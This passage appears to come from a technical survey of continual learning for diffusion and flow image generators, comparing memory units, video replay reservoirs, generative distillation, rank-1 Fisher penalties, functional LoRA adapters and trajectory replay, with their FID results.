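Ye and Bors, in *Lifelong Scalable Generative System via Online Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2025), kept a single diffusion model and changed its memory. Their Dynamic Expansion Memory Unit, one of the memories organised in groups, stores at most 2,000 images in total, divided into units of fixed size. An autoencoder trains alongside the diffusion model, and the current unit keeps the images that the autoencoder reconstructs worst. When the unit's latent codes differ enough from those of every frozen unit, the program freezes it and starts a new one.

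The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of samples through a kernel. Ye and Bors use a linear kernel, which reduces the measure to the squared distance between the average codes. It therefore can't distinguish a unit with half its codes at −1 and half at 1 from a unit with all its codes at 0.

When the memory exceeds its limit, the program finds the two most similar units and deletes one. Ye and Bors want to keep the unit that differs more from the rest, but their formula adds up similarities and keeps the unit with the larger total, which is the more redundant one. The mistake does limited harm because the program still removes one of two similar units.

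An expanding version, DEMU-D, also adds diffusion models. It generates a batch from each existing model and starts a new model if the incoming images differ enough from every batch. The Dynamic Expansion Diffusion Model avoids this repeated generation.

The table gives the FID of generated images, with the number of diffusion models in brackets where Ye and Bors report it. The four small datasets arrive in five parts of two classes each. The last column gives scores for a single diffusion model with a random memory. These scores come from the memory-unit paper, except those for CelebA and ImageNet.

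| Stream | Dynamic Expansion Diffusion Model | Memory units, one model | Memory units, mixture | Random memory, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 34.26 | 20.18 | 19.23 (7) | 63.26 |
| Split Fashion | 53.78 | 43.34 | 37.64 (5) | 82.23 |
| Split SVHN | 54.79 | 62.12 | 53.49 (7) | 87.22 |
| Split CIFAR10 | 82.12 | 83.67 | 78.70 (6) | 106.18 |
| CelebA and chairs | 69.52 | 81.53 | 79.79 | 183.72 |
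| CelebA and CACD | – | 73.11 | 69.85 | 103.52 |
| CelebA and ImageNet | 116.77 | – | – | 196.62 |
| Split MINI-ImageNet | 140.19 | 141.66 | 123.65 | 181.15 |

As with VAEs, the choice of stored images matters a lot. Across the four small datasets, replacing the random memory with memory units lowered the single model's average FID from 84.7 to 52.3. Adding four to six more diffusion models lowered it only to 47.3. The single model with memory units also had a slightly better average than the Dynamic Expansion Diffusion Model (56.2), which did better on SVHN and on faces and chairs.

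Neither paper reports the variation between runs, but both test a diffusion model with a random memory. Its scores on the six streams they share differ by 1.0 to 1.8 points between the papers. If that difference reflects ordinary variation between runs, the mixture's lead of 1 point on Split MNIST could be due to chance, but its leads of 5 to 9 points on the other small datasets are probably real.

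The type of generator doesn't determine the result by itself. In the same comparison, the 2024 cluster memory that uses a combined VAE and GAN scored 74.97 on Split CIFAR10, better than any diffusion model in the table.

Ye and Bors also tested the expanding version on Split MNIST with parts removed. Without the deletion of similar units, FID rose from 19.23 to 33.79, because the memory filled up before the stream ended and could not store later images. This shows that the program has to free memory, but it does not test the rule for choosing which unit to delete. Choosing images at random within a unit gave an FID of 25.41. Using only one diffusion model gave 23.12, or 20.18 after they adjusted the threshold for new units, so tuning removed most of the apparent benefit of extra models on this stream.

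### A video stream with no boundaries

These split datasets still change abruptly. *Lifelong Learning of Video Diffusion Models From a Single Video Stream* (Yoo, He and colleagues, 2024) instead trained a diffusion model on one continuous video of a million frames. The model receives a few frames and learns to denoise the next few, then the window moves forward by one frame. A reservoir keeps earlier pieces of the video for replay.

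In one of their videos, two coloured balls bounce around a box while the blue component of their colours rises steadily. The expansion criteria for VAEs could easily miss such a gradual change within a single kind of image, but a reservoir does not have to detect it. With a reservoir of 1.5 hours from a 28-hour video, about 5% of the stream, the model did as well as one trained on the whole video in random order. The Fréchet Video Distance, FID's counterpart for video, was 5.0 with the reservoir and 5.8 with random order. On a separate test video, the scores were 5.7 and 5.9.

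Without the reservoir, the distance on the training video was 357.4. The model had mainly lost the colours, since its error in predicting the balls' positions rose only from 2.0 to 2.6. In a version of the video without colour drift, training without a reservoir worked almost as well (4.7, against 4.9 with it). So replay was needed because the data changed, and the strong similarity between neighbouring frames did little harm by itself.

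The test is easier than generating images from nothing, because the model continues a video from five real frames, which show it which colours to use. The result is still good evidence that a plain reservoir works for a single diffusion model when there are no tasks at all. Yoo and colleagues also report results comparable to ordinary training on more complex streams, including dashcam footage and recordings of the game Minecraft.

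### Copying the denoiser instead of the images

Most other work on diffusion models updates a single model when the experimenter announces a new task. This setting is easier because the announcements indicate when to save a copy of the old model and how many tasks to balance. *CCD* (2025) even builds its theory around the transitions between tasks.

Masip, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation*, first showed why ordinary generative replay fails for diffusion models. The old model generates an image, the program adds noise $\epsilon$ to it, and the new model learns to predict $\epsilon$. This treats the generated image as ground truth. If the image is blurry, the new model learns to turn noise into blurry images, and its own samples are blurrier still.

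Generative distillation changes the target. The old model still generates an image and the program still adds noise, but the new model now learns to match the old model's noise prediction:

$$\big\|\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t,t)-\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t,t)\big\|^2.$$

The flawed image only determines where the new model copies the old one.

A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the data are Gaussian with variance 4, and coarse sampling produces images with variance 3. For data with variance $v$, the best noise prediction is

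$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\alpha_t v+1-\alpha_t}\,x_t.$$

With $\alpha_t=\tfrac12$, this is $0.28x_t$ for the real data and $0.35x_t$ for the generated data. Ordinary replay trains the new model to output $0.35x_t$, so it represents data with variance 3. Distillation trains it to output $0.28x_t$ even though the images are wrong, so a student that matches its teacher exactly still represents data with variance 4. In practice the match isn't exact, so some error remains.

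Masip and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary replay on Fashion and CIFAR10, each split into five tasks of two classes. To limit computation, the old model took two steps to generate a Fashion image and ten for a CIFAR10 image. FID on Fashion was 23.5 with distillation and 211.8 with ordinary replay. On CIFAR10, distillation lowered FID by a factor of 2.28. Ordinary replay remained worse on Fashion even when the old model took 100 steps. Distillation on pure noise instead of generated images also beat ordinary replay, although the model then produced too many images of the newest classes. The targets therefore matter more than the quality of the images, but realistic images still help preserve variety.

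The method adds only one pass through the old network per training step. But Masip and colleagues chose the weight of the distillation term after training on the whole sequence several times, which a system learning from a real stream could not do.

### A penalty along one direction

Elastic weight consolidation is a 2017 method that penalises changes to important weights. If $\theta_k$ are the weights after task $k$, it adds the penalty

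$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k(\theta-\theta_k)^\top F_k(\theta-\theta_k),$$

where $F_k$ is the Fisher matrix, the average of $gg^\top$ over the gradients $g$ for single images. The full matrix is too large for most networks, so programs usually keep only its diagonal.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, found that the diagonal is a poor substitute in diffusion models. At high noise levels, $x_t$ is almost entirely noise, so the best prediction is close to a scaled copy of the input, whatever the image. The gradients for different images then point in nearly the same direction. This makes the Fisher matrix approximately $c\,\mu\mu^\top$, where $\mu$ is the average gradient and $c$ is a number, and the penalty becomes

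$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k c_k\big(\mu_k^\top(\theta-\theta_k)\big)^2.$$

For example, suppose a model has two weights and all its gradients are parallel to $(1,1)$. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 does not change the loss to a first approximation. With $c=1$ and $\mu=(1,1)$, the quadratic form is 0 for this change and 4 for raising both weights by 1. The diagonal version gives 2 in both cases, so it penalises a harmless change as much as a harmful one.

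In a small diffusion model trained on MNIST, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix was typically ten to a hundred times as large as the others, which supports the approximation. A theoretical difficulty is that $\mu$, the gradient of the whole training loss, is zero at an exact optimum, so its direction is meaningful only because training stops short of that point.

The storage the penalty needs also grows about as fast as in a mixture that adds a full model for each task. Diagonal penalties for several tasks can be merged into one, but each task's $\mu_k$ is as large as the model and has to be kept separately.

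The penalty worked only when combined with generative distillation. On ImageNet in 20 tasks of 50 classes, with images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, average FID was 74.3 with the penalty alone, 69.0 with distillation alone and 48.5 with both. A model trained on all the data together scored 11.7. Distillation alone began to deteriorate around the tenth task, so copying the denoiser slows the build-up of errors but does not stop it.

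Wang and colleagues also found that forgetting, measured by the rise in FID, fell from 46.2 with distillation alone to 15.2 when the penalty was added. Subtracting forgetting from the final average FID gives the average FID just after each task, which was 22.8 with distillation alone and 33.3 with both. The penalty seems to have made new tasks harder to learn on this stream, although the forgetting score for distillation has a standard error of 12.9. The same calculation shows no such effect on MNIST, Fashion or CIFAR10.

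Wang, Gupta and MacLellan (2026), in *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner*, interpret the penalty as a trust region, a neighbourhood of the old weights that the model should not leave. Replay moves the model towards weights that suit both old and new tasks, and the penalty keeps it near them. On 500 ImageNet classes split into ten tasks, average FID was 44.5 with the combination and 53.4 with distillation alone, and forgetting was 10.6 and 18.2 respectively. Average FID just after each task was about the same (33.9 and 35.2), so here the penalty did not noticeably hinder learning of new tasks.

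They also measured how quickly the model recovered its performance on the first task after each change of task. With the combination, FID returned to within 30% of its original value in at most 55 updates every time, but with distillation alone it did so only after the first three changes. Neither method met a stricter limit of 10% after the third task. The combination also came first on ten robot-control tasks, with a success rate of 88.3% against 85.3% for replay. They note that the approach may help less when tasks differ so much that no weights near the old ones suit them all.

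### Small adapters on a frozen model

Frozen parameters avoid both replay and drift, but a complete diffusion model is an expensive component. Enescu and Sahbi (2025), in *Deep Generative Continual Learning using Functional LoRA*, add only a few thousand parameters for each new class. They train a flow model on the first task and freeze it. For a later class $y$, each adapted layer gets two short vectors $a_y$ and $b_y$, which rescale its weights:

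$$W_y=W_0\odot(a_y b_y^\top).$$

This is essentially the BatchEnsemble formula with one member per class. To make it more flexible, FunLoRA applies functions, such as cosines of several frequencies, to the entries of $a_y b_y^\top$ and adds up the results. The scaling factors for different pairs of channels can then vary more independently, with almost no extra parameters.

Training on a new class does not change the base or the older vectors, so the model cannot forget. Adapting the most useful layers takes 9,728 parameters per class. At four bytes each, they take as much space as 13 CIFAR images, whereas each VAE component for Split CIFAR10 took as much as tens of thousands of images. Storage is therefore largely no longer an objection to using components, apart from the space the base needs.

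The method needs class labels both to train the vectors and to choose them when generating an image. Its base also learns only from the first task, which contains two classes in the CIFAR-10 experiments and 20 in the five-task version of CIFAR-100. Enescu and Sahbi measure success by training a classifier on the generated images and testing it on real ones. On CIFAR-100, the classifier reached 58.1% when they adapted only the selected layers and 60.5% when they adapted every layer. Like the scores for Deep Generative Replay, these do not measure how much of the image distribution the model retained.

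Adapters are common in related work on personalising large text-to-image models. Guo and colleagues describe tasks that each contain only three to five images with text prompts. The base model in this work has already learned from a vast number of images, so it is much less likely to lack useful features.

### Trajectory replay

*Trajectory Replay* (Palma, Jones and colleagues, 2026) extends to flow models the idea of copying the old model's predictions, and avoids generating complete images. When a new task arrives, the method freezes the old velocity field $b_t$ and trains a new field $v_t$ on two kinds of data.

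For the old tasks, the program draws noise and a random time $t$ between 0 and 1. It follows the frozen model's path from the noise, stops at time $t$, and trains $v_t$ to match $b_t$ at that point. For the new task, it draws a real image $x_1$ and noise $x_0$, forms the intermediate image $tx_1+(1-t)x_0$, and trains $v_t$ to predict $x_1-x_0$, as in ordinary flow matching. The objective is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\|v_t(x)-b_t(x)\|^2+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\|v_t(x)-(x_1-x_0)\|^2.$$

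Because the stopping times are spread evenly, the solver covers only half of each path on average, which roughly halves the computation needed for simulation. Solver errors may take the program to slightly wrong intermediate images, but it still copies the frozen model's actual velocity at those images. Generative distillation has a similar advantage, but it must finish each image before adding noise to it again.

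If $p_t$ and $p'_t$ are the densities of intermediate images for the old and new data, and $b'_t$ is the velocity that a model of the new data alone would learn, the best solution is

$$v_t^*(x)=\frac{\lambda p_t(x)\,b_t(x)+(1-\lambda)p'_t(x)\,b'_t(x)}{\lambda p_t(x)+(1-\lambda)p'_t(x)}.$$

The new field follows the old velocity where old images are much more common, and the new velocity where new images are much more common. Palma and colleagues prove that this field generates exactly the mixture of the two datasets in which a fraction $\lambda$ of the images are old.

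In the two-value example, suppose the old data are 0s and the new data are 4s. At $t=\tfrac12$, the velocity towards 0 is $-2x$ and the velocity towards 4 is $2(4-x)$. Near $x=0$, intermediate points on the way to 0 are about 3,000 times as common as points on the way to 4, so with $\lambda=\tfrac12$ the model keeps almost exactly the old velocity. At $x=1$, the two kinds of point are equally common and the velocities are −2 and 6, so the combined velocity is 2. With $\lambda=\tfrac34$, it is 0. Raising $\lambda$ moves the dividing line so that more of the noise goes to 0, whereas training on the new data alone would send all of it to 4.

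The weight therefore sets how much of the model's output comes from the old tasks. If it is constant, the earliest tasks' shares shrink with each new task. With $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the first of five tasks would have a share of only one sixteenth. Setting $\lambda=k/(k+1)$ after $k$ tasks gives all tasks equal shares. Palma and colleagues also test an adaptive version, which trains the model with several values of $\lambda$ at each change of task and keeps the one with the best validation score on old and new tasks. This needs validation data from the old tasks, or at least their feature statistics, so it partly gives up the advantage of not keeping past data.

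An optional second network learns the average velocity over a time interval, so the program can compute an intermediate image in one or a few evaluations instead of following the path step by step.

The table gives the final FID over all classes on Fashion and CIFAR10, each split into five tasks, and on 100 ImageNet classes split into three tasks. The flow models with replay use a full solver.

| Method | Fashion | CIFAR10 | ImageNet-100 |
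|---|---|---|---|
| Training on all data together | 12.5 | 25.9 | 50.7 |
| Diffusion, no protection | 67.7 | 53.6 | 105.8 |
| Diffusion, generative replay | 184.9 | 84.3 | 106.3 |
| Diffusion, generative distillation | 25.5 | 38.5 | 85.5 |
| Flow, generative replay, equal shares | 63.9 | 92.4 | 91.3 |
| Flow, generative replay, adaptive | 35.0 | 43.3 | 88.4 |
| Trajectory replay, equal shares | 22.1 | 38.6 | 70.4 |
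| Trajectory replay, adaptive | 21.1 | 31.4 | 70.0 |

On Fashion and CIFAR10, ordinary replay in a diffusion model gave a worse FID than no protection against forgetting. Trajectory replay had the lowest FID on all three datasets, apart from training on all the data together. On CIFAR10, however, it beat distillation only with the adaptive weight, and the two methods tied with equal shares. Distillation also used a diffusion model, so the comparison does not isolate the replay method.

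The comparison within flow models is cleaner. When the program jumped to each replayed state in a single evaluation, with equal shares, ordinary replay had an FID of 180.2 on CIFAR10, compared with 36.8 for trajectory replay. This strongly supports the claim that trajectory replay is less sensitive to sampling errors.

Palma and colleagues also trained a model on microscope images of human cells in which researchers had suppressed particular genes. The three tasks were experiments run weeks apart with the same 1,071 genetic changes, so they differed only in conditions such as staining and imaging. After training on the third experiment, FID over all three was 17.2 for trajectory replay with equal shares and 16.8 with adaptive weights, compared with 22.2 for ordinary replay. On the oldest experiment alone, trajectory replay scored about 40 and ordinary replay about 71. Generative distillation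 did worse than training with no protection, although it had done well on ordinary photographs. Replaying stored images still scored a few points better than trajectory replay.

None of the image streams had more than five tasks. Palma and colleagues acknowledge that each update inherits the frozen model's errors and that these may compound over longer sequences.

### Single models without task boundaries

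Researchers have tested single diffusion models on unlabelled streams, but with stored real images, as in the memory units of Ye and Bors and the video reservoir of Yoo and colleagues. The published tests of generative distillation, the rank-1 penalty, FunLoRA and trajectory replay all rely on known task changes.

Trajectory replay could probably do without the number of tasks. The program could set $\lambda$ from the number of images instead, which would give every past image the same weight. Deciding when to freeze a new copy of the model is harder. If the program waited too long after an unmarked change of task, the model would already have overwritten part of what the copy was supposed to preserve.

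Freezing a copy at regular intervals would avoid this, but the old data would pass from one model to the next many more times. On Split MNIST in five parts, a new copy every 1,000 images would pass the first two digits through more than 40 copies by the end of the stream, instead of four. Distillation had already begun to deteriorate after about ten tasks on ImageNet. The timing of CURL's snapshots raised the same problem with VAEs.

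A mixture of frozen models avoids repeated copying, but it still has to detect changes in the stream. The two 2025 papers by Ye and his co-authors demonstrate this detection on Split MNIST, where every boundary is sharp. Their mixtures also keep real images, as does the diffusion version of the growing teacher. So for developers who are not allowed to store past data, none of these approaches provides a diffusion method with published results on an unlabelled, changing stream.
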